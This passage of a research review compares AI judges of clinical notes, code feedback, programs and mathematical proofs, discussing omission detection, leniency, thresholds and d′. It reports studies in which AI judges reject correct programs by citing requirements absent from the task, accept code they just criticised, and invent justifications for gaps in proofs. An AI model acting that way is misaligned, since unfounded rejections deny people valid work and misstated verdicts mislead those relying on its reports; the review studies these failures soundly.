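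Fox and colleagues then used GEPA, an automated method, to search for a better prompt. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, gives a second model a description of the mistakes, and has that model rewrite the prompt. It keeps rewrites that score better. The main search used 45 consultations to improve the prompts and another 20 to choose between them. They kept 47 back for a final test.

The winning prompt for the whole-note judge gained 7.3 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations, which alone would have suggested a substantial improvement. On the 47 consultations it gained only 0.4 points, far less than the variation between repeated runs of the original prompt. It also detected fewer omissions than the original, 8.4% against 13.0%, at the same false-alarm rate.

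### Listing the facts and checking each one

Replacing the question of whether anything was missing with a series of checks for specific facts helped Fox and colleagues' pipeline find omissions. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists about 39 clinically important facts. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then receives the note and the list, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. If it marks a fact absent, another model call searches the note for that fact and can overrule the judge only by quoting the words in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

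One test note no longer mentioned the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, so nothing in it contradicted the transcript on the allergy. The best whole-note judge read the transcript and the note together and scored the note eight times for faithfulness and completeness. The combined score stayed at or above the threshold of 8 in all three runs, so the judge never flagged the note.

In the pipeline, the allergy was on the list before any judge received the note, so the judge had to give a verdict on it and marked it absent. Because the allergy was graded critical, that verdict alone was enough to flag the note, and the reader knew from the flag what to look for. A physician who didn't know either judge's decision confirmed that the allergy was missing.

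On the full test, the pipeline caught 24.6% of all omissions and 39.7% of those graded critical, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Much of this performance depends on how it uses the verdicts. Averaging them into a coverage score makes omissions hard to detect, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. On the 47 held-out consultations, sound notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. A threshold on that average caught 7.6% of omissions at a 2.1% false-alarm rate, while the rule about critical facts used the same verdicts and caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

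The other method came from an early run of the prompt search. The winning prompt told the judge to mentally list the important facts in the consultation and then check the note for them, which none of the starting prompts had done. With reasoning switched off, this failed, and the judge flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of sound ones. Fox and colleagues then gave the same prompt a large reasoning budget, ran it three times and took the majority verdict. With any score below 10 counted as a flag, it caught 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms.

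This prompt costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline when there is one note per consultation. It also remains good at detecting added errors, with a paired discrimination of 0.978. The pipeline's coverage score reaches only 0.661 on added errors because inventing a fact doesn't reduce coverage, so anyone using the pipeline needs a second judge for them. However, the pipeline identifies which fact is missing and raises fewer false alarms.

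Neither method could reliably detect an omission when the deleted fact was restated elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of those 57 notes, and the evolved prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. Whether these notes are flawed is debatable, since the information is still there. Fox and colleagues argue that they are, because in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who checks only the allergy section would not see an allergy mentioned only in the treatment plan. Without these cases, the pipeline's detection rate would be about 31% and the evolved prompt's about 44%.

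### How much the list contributes

If the whole-note judge's only obstacle were the lack of a fact list, supplying one should solve most of the problem. Fox and colleagues tested this on the held-out notes by adding the pipeline's fact list to the judge's prompt and still asking for a single score.

| Judge, reasoning off unless stated | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| Whole-note score | 0.570 |
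| Whole-note score, with fact list | 0.634 |
| Whole-note score, with high reasoning | 0.670 |
| Whole-note score, with fact list and high reasoning | 0.699 |
| Separate verdict on each listed fact | 0.786 |

The list alone provided about a third of the improvement, though this estimate is uncertain because it comes from one run. The rest came from requiring a verdict on each fact. With the list in its prompt, the judge used only four different scores across 198 notes. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between judging single words and listing them all. A judge therefore misses omissions partly because nothing tells it what to look for, as the structural explanation holds, and partly because a single overall verdict doesn't make it check for each item.

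The main comparison switched off reasoning for the whole-note judges, and it's fair to complain that this handicapped them. The table partly addresses that complaint. Turning reasoning on closed nearly half of the distance between these judges and the pipeline. The gap between added errors and omissions remained because scores on added errors rose as well, though only 20 pairs in this subset had added errors. Reasoning barely improved the results of a prompt that Fox and colleagues carefully wrote by hand, with eight worked examples about omissions.

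The evolved prompt is weaker evidence for listing than Fox and colleagues suggest when they treat it as a second, independent discovery of the same remedy. With the same reasoning budget, its paired discrimination was 0.669, compared with 0.670 for the plain whole-note prompt. The evolved prompt stood out because it gave nearly every sound note exactly 10, which made "below 10" a workable threshold. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the plain prompt would do the same.

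The results suggest that Gemini may not need an instruction to list facts. When it was asked the plain question and every score below 10 was flagged, it detected 44.9% of omissions with 9.6% false alarms, which meets Fox and colleagues' standard for usable detection. They caution that the threshold may not work on other notes, but the same is true of the evolved prompt's threshold. The pipeline still has an advantage on Gemini, though a much smaller one than on GPT-5.4. On the held-out notes, at a 2.1% false-alarm rate, it detected 22.1% of omissions, against 16.5% for the plain question.

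### Whether the benchmark favours its own remedy

The pipeline lists a transcript's facts and looks for each one in the note, which is also how Fox and colleagues made the benchmark. The same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, wrote the fact lists for both. The pipeline might therefore succeed because it reproduces the answer key.

In reply, they point to a deliberately simple version of the method with its own prompts, in which GPT-5.4 extracted about 62 facts from each transcript. Flagging every note that didn't fully cover those facts didn't work, because it flagged 98.7% of sound notes. But on the held-out pairs, the method's coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.801, as good as the pipeline's best run, so the result doesn't depend on a shared model or shared prompts. They also cite the physician's review of ten notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-note judge disagreed.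 The physician sided with the pipeline every time, although two of those cases were not a fair comparison, because the whole-note judge could have been reacting to a different flaw.

These replies do not resolve a deeper form of the objection. The benchmark defines an omission as a fact from the transcript that is missing from the note, which suits any method that lists the transcript's facts. Clinicians may think some of those facts were rightly left out. The physician, who is also one of the paper's authors, graded ten facts whose absence had triggered a flag and at first called only one critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician accepted six as critical and all ten as worth recording. Fox and colleagues call the lack of independently labelled omissions their main unresolved problem. An outside clinician has checked the severity rubric but none of the judges' verdicts.

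All the added errors come from an earlier build of the benchmark and most omissions from a later one, but this difference can't explain much of the gap. Limiting the comparison to the newer omissions lowered the best judge's omission score from 0.634 to 0.610, which widened the gap slightly. That implies a score of about 0.68 on the older omissions, still far below the judge's 0.939 on added errors from the same build. The MEDEC result points the same way.

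Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since they build evaluation tools at a company called Composo and recommend a pipeline they designed. Some of their findings are unfavorable to the company. Their production judge did poorly on omissions, and a single cheap prompt caught more of them than their pipeline did. They have published the pairs, the prompts and the judges' answers, so others can repeat the main test.

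### Notes from real scribes

Planted omissions are more clear-cut than natural ones. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues had collected notes from three commercial scribes and used AI models to find and verify errors in them. They ran three judges, with the same thresholds as in the benchmark, on 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 in which the models had found no errors.

| Judge | Planted: detection | Planted: false alarms | Real notes: detection | Real notes: false alarms |
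|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best whole-note judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The thresholds didn't transfer to the real notes, where false alarms rose roughly eightfold for the pipeline and sevenfold for the evolved prompt. At these settings, both would be too noisy to use. Fox and colleagues respond that many of these false alarms may be genuine omissions, because the earlier search could have missed some in the 174 notes treated as clean. A real note can be incomplete in many places, and the pipeline found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark, where each planted pair has one known gap.

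They then reset the evolved prompt's threshold using the real notes, and it caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions at a 5.2% false-alarm rate. The whole-note judge had caught 29.9% at a 9.8% false-alarm rate. The evolved prompt still does better, but its lead is much smaller than on planted omissions, and choosing a threshold on the same notes used to test it tends to make the result look better than it is. They didn't reset the pipeline's threshold, so they haven't shown that it has a usable one for real notes.

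Detection is also hard to interpret here because the 87 notes contained 284 verified errors of all kinds, and a judge that returns only a score may have been reacting to an added error rather than to an omission. The pipeline can be checked more closely because it lists specific facts. In 34 of the 45 notes it flagged, an automatic comparison of the wording matched at least one of these facts to the omission verified in the earlier study. This is the best evidence that the method finds natural omissions, though models supplied both of the texts compared.

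### Completeness without a transcript

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2026) got a similar negative result when they asked three models to judge whether chatbot answers to patients' questions left out something important. They used 540 answers from the MedExpert collection, in which clinicians had marked omissions, and 1,281 from OpenAI's HealthBench, where a model had applied clinicians' criteria to decide which answers were complete. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one comparison in which the judge and the answer key used the same criteria.

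Adding worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information mostly changed the judges' threshold for flagging problems. On MedExpert, one judge, Llama 3.3, raised its detection rate from 17% to 75%, but its precision implies that its false alarm rate also rose, from about 14% to nearly 70%. Its AUC rose only from 0.50 to 0.54. DeLucia and colleagues describe AUC as flat throughout, which is slightly overstated. On HealthBench, the same additions raised AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 for Llama with a three-point scale, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.58 for GPT-5 Mini.

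They also compared the judges' reasons with the clinicians'. When both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons cited the same omission only 24.6% of the time and had nothing in common 30.2% of the time. One answer concerned lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's reason was that it lacked a list of warning signs and conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A benchmark would count this as a correct detection, but adding that list would not address the clinician's concern. GPT-5 Mini did the matching, so the percentages are approximate.

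This study supports Fox and colleagues' finding that open questions about completeness fail. It had no added errors for comparison, so it doesn't test the asymmetry. It also shows a limit of their remedy. In one condition, a model wrote a checklist for each MedExpert question and a judge checked the answer against it item by item. AUC was 0.50 to 0.51, no better than chance. The pipeline's lists came from a record of what the doctor and patient had said, but the chatbot's answer had no transcript behind it, so the model had to decide for itself what a complete answer should contain.

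Even with a full record, someone has to decide which facts are important. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record clinicians had covered in their own summaries. For a new AI-written summary, the model ranks the sentences in the record, and a language model checks whether the summary covers the top 100. The comparison system differed only in using a language model to rank the sentences. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions per summary from each system, across 25 admissions. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary with the trained ranking and 3.3 with the language model's. Both systems checked the summary sentence by sentence, so the difference came from the ranking. The study doesn't show how much the sentence-by-sentence check helped,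 because it didn't include a judge that was only asked what was missing.

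## The case that judges are lenient

A judge may suspect that an output is flawed and still accept it because the suspicion falls below its threshold for flagging. Some researchers think this is the main reason judges miss flaws. They argue that judges accept by default and that a different prompt or decision rule can make them catch more. This explanation applies to every kind of flaw, so it predicts that judges will also miss many errors that are visible in the text.

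### Accepting by default

Jain and colleagues tested language models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Language models commented on each program, and human experts marked every comment by six of those models as valid or invalid. Fourteen models then judged the comments, using the assignment, the student's code, a proposed correction and the test results. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones, a pattern Jain and colleagues call "agreeableness bias".

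The experts rejected a comment if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that didn't exist, and about four in five of the 453 invalid comments gave wrong advice. None of the invalid comments was an omission. The judges could check each claim against the program, so the lack of a list of things to look for doesn't explain why they missed these errors. The errors may have been hard to spot, since a judge has to work out what the code does and what the student was trying to do.

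The prompt may also have encouraged acceptance. It included a warning that comments might be invalid and an instruction to write a short analysis before each verdict, but it had only one worked example, and the comment that Jain and colleagues print from that example is labeled "valid". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* found that examples leaning toward acceptance can raise acceptance rates considerably.

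Thakur and colleagues had noticed the same leniency in 2024 and tried to measure it. They assumed a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guesses. They then estimated how often it guesses "correct", which an unbiased judge would do half the time. The estimates were 69% for GPT-4 Turbo, 90% for Llama 3 70B and 99% for Llama 2 70B. Leniency wasn't universal, since JudgeLM-7B, a model trained for judging, guessed "correct" only 19% of the time.

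Thakur and colleagues found that some of their judges even accepted "Sure", an obviously wrong answer, to trivia questions. This may not be leniency, because they suspect that the judges became confused and assessed the reference answer instead.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The judges had the correct answers, but the three best still made 60–65% of their errors by accepting a wrong solution. The gap between how often they accepted wrong solutions and how often they rejected right ones is probably larger than this split suggests, because most of the solutions were presumably right. The two models that wrote them had solved 95% and 82% of the problems in one of the mathematics sets.

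Some of this apparent leniency may come from mistakes in the answer key. A program extracted the final answer from each solution and counted the solution as wrong if it couldn't find an answer. A judge that correctly accepted such a solution would appear to have missed an error.

Laddha and colleagues also tried to change the judges' verdicts by giving them personas. A lenient persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, because it began to accept wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. A strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it began to reject correct answers. The accuracy of stronger judges barely changed. In quick verdicts, it varied across six personas by less than 0.1 points for Qwen3-14B and by about half a point for Phi-4. However, a judge's threshold can shift while its accuracy stays the same,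 because a stricter judge may catch more flaws and raise an equal number of extra false alarms.

### Two judges with the same sensitivity

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments in Jain and colleagues' test and wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid ones, both the highest rates of any judge. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to report a difference, so it can show whether Gemini was better at recognising flaws or only readier to flag them.

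Suppose that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the judge. Across sound outputs, suspicion follows a bell curve. Across flawed outputs, it follows a second bell curve with the same spread but a higher average. The judge flags everything above its threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

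Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell flawed outputs from sound ones.

Jain and colleagues don't make this calculation. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal variance, which can't be confirmed from yes-or-no verdicts. The rates in the "typical judge" row are the limits they give for most of their judges, not the results of any one model.

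| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | z(detection) | z(false alarm) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge | 25% | 4% | −0.674 | −1.751 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 16.2% | 0.088 | −0.986 | 1.07 |

On these assumptions, Gemini was no better than the typical judge at telling valid comments from invalid ones. Both had a d′ of about 1.07, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78. But Gemini had a lower threshold for flagging a comment: about one standard deviation more suspicious than the average valid comment, compared with 1.75 for the typical judge.

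If 75 of 1,000 comments were invalid, Gemini would catch about 40 of them and raise 150 false alarms, while the typical judge would catch about 19 and raise 37. Gemini is the better choice if a missed flaw is much worse than a false alarm.

Choosing judges by plain accuracy would favour even more lenient judges. With a d′ of 1.07 and 7.5% of outputs flawed, a judge whose threshold maximises accuracy would flag about 0.2% of sound outputs and catch about 4% of flaws.

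### Letting four judges overrule ten

Jain and colleagues also combined their 14 judges into a panel. Under majority voting, the panel caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because the other judges outvoted the few that noticed an error. They then tried a minority veto, in which the panel rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid. With the veto, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

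Missing verdicts also made little difference to the veto, but they made majority voting less accurate. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were unusable at first, often because a judge had not reproduced the comment it was assessing. Before Jain and colleagues repaired some of these, majority voting misjudged one model's share of valid comments by 14.8 percentage points. After the repairs, its largest error was 4.8 points, compared with 2.8 points for the veto. They set the veto at four votes because that number worked best on comments the experts had already labelled, so the rule may do somewhat worse on new ones.

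The veto mainly lowers the panel's threshold. Its d′ is about 1.20, slightly higher than the single judges'. At the panel's false-alarm rate of 4.5%, a judge with a d′ of 1.07 would catch about 27% of invalid comments, so pooling 14 models adds about four points. Jain and colleagues don't report how many valid comments the majority vote rejected. If it was about 1.9%, the two voting rules have the same d′, and the whole rise in the share of invalid comments caught, from 19.2% to 30.9%, comes from the lower threshold.

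No voting rule can catch a flaw that every judge misses. The 14 judges all missed the same 26% of invalid comments according to the paper's text, or about 29% according to a figure caption. If each judge had caught 20% of the invalid comments independently of the others, only about 4% would have escaped all of them. This suggests that some errors look sound to every model. Rejecting a comment whenever any judge objects would catch at most 71–74% of invalid comments and could reject as many as 42% of valid ones.

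### Judges that reject correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that AI judges leaned toward rejection in similar work, which suggests that leniency is not a fixed trait. They gave five models a description of a programming task and a short Python program, and asked whether the program met the description. The models could not run the code. The study used more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one.

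Jin and Chen used three prompts. The simplest asked only for yes or no, and another also asked for an explanation. The longest told the judge that if it answered no, it should explain the fault and repair the code. These are the results on HumanEval, with the detection rate before the slash and the false-alarm rate after it:

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
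|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% / 26.2% | 100% / 58.5% | 100% / 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% / 25.6% | 92.7% / 23.2% | 94.5% / 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6% / 26.2% | 98.8% / 34.1% | 99.4% / 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% / 57.3% | 93.3% / 86.6% | 93.9% / 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% / 35.9% | 85.4% / 31.1% | 95.1% / 48.8% |

Even with the simplest prompt, every judge rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. On MBPP, the judges rejected between 35% and 75% of them. The repair prompt raised the number of correct MBPP programs that GPT-4o rejected from 184 to 451. GPT-4o also missed almost no bugs with the repair prompt, but it had missed only 19 before.

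Jin and Chen call this overcorrection. They sorted the reasons the judges gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In nearly half, the judges claimed a fault in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In 14%, they relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. Some rejections may have been reasonable, since a short description can allow more than one reading. The longest prompt may also have led the judges to expect a fault, because it asked for further work only after a "no".

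The same prompt affected the models differently. Gemini distinguished correct from incorrect programs about equally well under all three prompts (d′ of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.0 on HumanEval), so asking for a repair mainly lowered its threshold. When Llama was asked for an explanation, it rejected most programs of both kinds, and its d′ fell from 0.8 to 0.4. Mistral became more lenient on HumanEval when asked for an explanation and stricter when asked for a repair as well.

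Some leniency persisted. On QuixBugs, Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs with each of the two shorter prompts. Some judges also accepted programs that they had just criticised. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for answers in which the verdict and the explanation disagreed, and it found 147 from Gemini. In 88% of these, Gemini accepted the program while describing a fault in it. A high threshold for rejection would produce this pattern, although Jin and Chen don't report how many of the faults were real. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, rejecting a program that its explanation supported in 93% of its own 61 contradictory answers.

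Jin and Chen labelled each bug in these programs by type, including missing logic, but they don't report how often the judges missed each type, so their results don't show whether omissions are especially hard to catch. Their breakdown covers only buggy programs that a judge correctly rejected, and shows how often the judge's explanation gave the right type of bug. Among these, the explanation was right for 81% of the missing-logic bugs, more than for any other type.

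That result may reflect the judge's habit of describing bugs as missing logic. In one example, a loop that counted digits stopped at the wrong value, and the judge described the bug as missing logic. The study therefore doesn't show whether missing logic escapes judges more often than other bugs. GPT-4o missed only four bugs on HumanEval even with the simplest prompt, which left little room for a difference.

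### Thresholds that differ by model

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for *UDHRBench* and collected answers from four chatbots. Two annotators marked each answer as respecting the declaration, violating it, or partly doing both. Four models then judged the same 3,356 clear-cut answers. The rates below come from the published counts, and the d′ values assume equal variance, as before.

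| Judge | Instructions only: detection / false alarms | d′ | With four examples: detection / false alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% / 11.2% | 2.5 | 88.3% / 9.5% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% / 8.6% | 2.3 | 81.2% / 6.4% | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.1% / 6.8% | 2.3 | 76.5% / 6.0% | 2.3 |
| Fanar | 25.7% / 0.9% | 1.7 | 45.2% / 2.7% | 1.8 |

Raad and colleagues report that Gemini, Grok and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, and that GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. This comparison uses counts, and the set had about twice as many acceptable answers as violations. GPT-4o-mini's error rates were nearly equal. With instructions only, it missed 10.2% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.2% of acceptable answers. Even by count, the claim about Gemini does not hold for the shortest prompt, with which it wrongly flagged 224 acceptable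 answers and missed 189 violations.

Fanar, a model from Qatar, is the best example of a lenient judge in this group. Adding four worked examples to its prompt raised its detection rate by almost 20 points and tripled its false-alarm rate from a very low level. Its d′ hardly changed, so the examples mostly lowered its threshold for flagging violations. Raad and colleagues similarly conclude that examples change a judge's strictness more than its ability to detect violations.

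A high threshold explains most of Fanar's deficit. Fanar's d′ implies that it would have caught about 69% of violations, instead of 26%, at GPT-4o-mini's false-alarm rate of 11.2%. GPT-4o-mini caught 90%, and the remaining 21-point gap reflects Fanar's weaker separability. This comparison is rough because Fanar's safety filter refused about a third of the requests, including a disproportionate share of the violations.

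Raad and colleagues also ran the judges on 711 answers that the annotators had labeled partly compliant. Neither "aligned" nor "misaligned" is correct for these answers, so the verdicts show only which way a judge leans. With the same instructions, GPT-4o-mini called 62.3% of them misaligned, while Fanar called 90.8% aligned. The four examples narrowed the gap between the judges but didn't change their order.

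Leniency here is measured against the annotators' standard, which is open to dispute. They counted one chatbot's answer as a violation because it supported heavier police patrols in some neighbourhoods based on crime statistics, even though it warned against harassment. A judge that accepts this answer may have detected everything the annotators did but applied a different standard. The annotators had also written the questions, and when they rechecked a sample of each other's labels, they agreed on 82%.

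### Comparing judges at the same false-alarm rate

Differences in threshold explain why judges of program code can be too lenient in one study and too strict in another, and why four examples can nearly double a judge's detection rate. A general inability to detect flaws would not produce that variation. But changing the threshold helps only if the judge already rates flawed work as more suspect than sound work, and on omissions from clinical notes, GPT-5.4's separability was close to chance.

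The best AUC that Fox and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 on those omissions was 0.575, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.27. A judge with that d′ would have to flag about 39% of the sound notes to catch half of the omissions. A judge with a d′ of 1.07 could catch half of the flaws with a false alarm rate of about 14%. Leniency can't be the main explanation for GPT-5.4's misses, but it was part of the problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which caught more than twice as many omissions at a lower threshold while its false alarm rate stayed below 10%.

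To find out whether a change to a judge improves its separability or only moves its threshold, researchers can compare detection at a matched false-alarm rate. The judge scores a set of sound outputs before and after the change, and researchers set each version's threshold so that it flags the same share of them, say 5%. Then they compare how many flawed outputs each version catches. If the changed judge no longer catches more, the change only made it stricter. This happened with the completeness instruction that Fox and colleagues tried on the MEDEC texts.

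Jin and Chen's remedy for overcorrection shows how much the choice of comparison matters. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a repair, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. It overturns the rejection if the original passes and the repair either changes nothing or breaks the program. With the repair prompt on HumanEval, the filter cut GPT-4o's false alarm rate from 70.7% to 23.2%, while its detection rate fell from 100% to 98.2%.

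GPT-4o had already reached 97.6% detection with 26.2% false alarms when it gave only a verdict, so most of the gain from the filter came from undoing the harm caused by the longer prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash did improve on its verdict-only results. With the filter, the share of buggy programs it missed fell from 8.5% to 6.4%, and the share of correct programs it wrongly rejected fell from 25.6% to 5.8%. However, the filter runs the benchmark's own tests, which most reviewers of new code don't have.

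Matching false-alarm rates requires graded scores. If a judge only answers yes or no, researchers can ask it several times and use the share of "no" answers as a score, or estimate the rest of the ROC curve from one point, as the d′ calculations do. They also need plenty of sound outputs, since a 5% false-alarm rate on 100 of them depends on five cases. Prompts that demand strictness, such as those for grading mathematical proofs, need the same comparison, because a stricter judge will catch more errors even if it is no better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

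## The case that judges find flaws when they are made to search

When someone asks a judge whether a proof is correct, the judge can follow the argument and agree with it without testing any step. Some researchers think this explains most missed flaws, and that the judge could have found them if the request had made it search. If they are right, telling a judge to carry out particular checks should raise its detection rate more than its false-alarm rate.

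### Two ways to miss an error in a proof

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models as judges of Olympiad proofs from three datasets. The proofs were written by other models and graded by human experts. Where grades ran from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The judges saw the problem and the proof, but no reference solution or rubric. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four smaller open models trailed GPT-5.2 and Gemini mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their rate of accepting flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while the rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

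Naik and colleagues then read the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in cases where it had missed errors, and found two patterns. Sometimes the judge repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it, as it did with a proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way. Other times the judge supplies a missing argument itself. When one proof left its case analysis incomplete, the judge made up a justification for the gap and passed the proof as if the proof had included it. The researchers report both patterns in all the models but don't count how often each occurs.

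The second habit matters for omissions because a judge that fills a gap has in some sense come across it but failed to report it. Madiraju's judges, which passed most solutions with a deleted step, may have done the same.

Proof Repair, one of the prompts Naik and colleagues tried, makes use of judges' habit of filling gaps. The judge must try to fix the proof and reject it if the fix needs specific, concrete changes, so filling a gap now counts as evidence against the proof. With this prompt, GPT-OSS-120B identified the incomplete case analysis it had passed before.

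Jin and Chen's repair prompt, by contrast, mostly made judges reject more correct programs. The order may matter, because their prompt asked for a repair only after the judge answered "no". In Proof Repair, the judge attempts the repair first and bases its verdict on what it finds.

### Twelve prompts and a vote

To test whether a small model could find the errors, Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write and revise prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. They used 140 flawed proofs and counted a detection only if the judge named the right error. Of the 12 resulting prompts, one tells the judge to quote a few sentences at a time and examine them, and another tells it to look for a counterexample to every lemma. Using all 12 prompts, the judge found all but three of the 140 errors. It found 108 with the strictest prompt alone, Extreme Skeptic, which tells it to assume the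 proof is wrong.

Extreme Skeptic alone missed 32 errors, but the comparison favors the full set because twelve prompts get twelve tries at each proof. The researchers don't report what Extreme Skeptic would find in twelve runs. Claude Code also developed the prompts on the same 140 proofs. It was told to keep them general, yet the lemma prompt warns about what happens when one removes an edge from a star-shaped graph, which seems to come from one particular proof. The prompts did work to some extent on other models. Using all 12, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 137 of the proofs and Qwen3.5-35B flagged 90, and about 85% of those detections matched the recorded error.

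A model, GPT-5 Mini, also described the error in each proof, using a reference solution and grading rubric. The researchers inspected 15 of the 140 descriptions. Even if all 15 were right, up to about a sixth of the whole set could be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B, the model under test, then decided whether its own answers matched the descriptions. The figure of 137 therefore depends on models agreeing about where each error lies, although human graders had established that the proofs were flawed.

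These prompts are too strict to use as judges. On the full set of 1,000 proofs from one dataset, single prompts rejected up to 37.3% of the correct ones, and a rule that rejected a proof whenever any prompt rejected it would reject at least as many. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time for balanced accuracy, which produced a vote over 12 calls. Five calls use the same general grading prompt. The other seven use specialised prompts, which check, for example, whether the conditions of each theorem hold or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked. Several of them tell the judge to accept trivial gaps. A proof is accepted if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

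With this vote, GPT-OSS-120B caught 86% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejected 14% of correct ones. GPT-5.2 caught 95% but rejected more correct proofs. The vote lowered both of the smaller model's error rates, which changing the threshold cannot do. Some of the 1,000 proofs were used to tune the vote, but it also helped on the other datasets. On one, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

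Two comparisons suggest that the improvement came from the separate checks. Running the best single prompt 12 times gave a smaller improvement, even with the most favourable voting threshold. Merging the 12 prompts into one long prompt gave results close to those of an ordinary prompt. Fox and colleagues found a similar effect with clinical notes, where a fact list helped much more when the judge had to give a verdict on each fact.

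### Fatal gaps marked as minor ones

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) gave their judge much more help, including a reference solution and a marking scheme. The judge, ProofGrader, uses OpenAI's o3 to score each proof from 0 to 7 five times and takes the median. On 435 model-written proofs, it came within one point of the expert score 77.7% of the time, while two human experts grading the same proof came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader overscored 10.8% of proofs by more than a point and underscored 12.2% by more than a point, so it wasn't lenient overall.

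The researchers read 50 proofs that ProofGrader had badly misjudged. In some, it had treated a fatal gap as a minor omission. One proof relied on the claim that a certain expression is never negative. Counterexamples show that this is false, so the whole argument fails, but ProofGrader tends to treat such a claim as merely unjustified and give partial credit. It also overscored proofs that were laid out like the marking scheme but had a false central claim, and one that used an elaborate construction without checking the condition the construction depended on.

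Searching harder for gaps would not have been enough to catch the false claim, because the judge can notice that a justification is missing and still misjudge how much it matters. Testing the claim with a few numbers would have shown that it was false. ProofGrader was also sometimes too harsh because it misjudged how much a flaw mattered. It treated a mislabelled point as a reason to reject everything after it, or marked a proof down for a false start that its author had abandoned.

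Without the reference material, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average, and proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points got 1.7 too many. On one problem from the Putnam competition, the judge with the material found that an inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point, while the judge without it called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 largest disagreements of this kind, and 80% involved polished proofs with basic logical errors.

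Making o3 review its own assessment did little to improve its scoring. When it criticised the assessment and then scored the proof again, its average error fell from 1.107 points to 1.055, and it was 1.058 after a final verdict. Listing the errors before scoring made o3 slightly less accurate, but it helped the weaker o4-mini.

### Longer reasoning and repeated readings

More reasoning helps judges find flaws up to a point, as we would expect if they miss flaws through lack of effort. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark each of 1,860 steps in solutions by three leading models of 2025, so the flaws were natural. When GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its score rose from 61.5 to 74.6. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of flawed steps flagged. It therefore penalises judges that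 do well on one but badly on the other, and part of the gain may come from the model flagging steps more readily.

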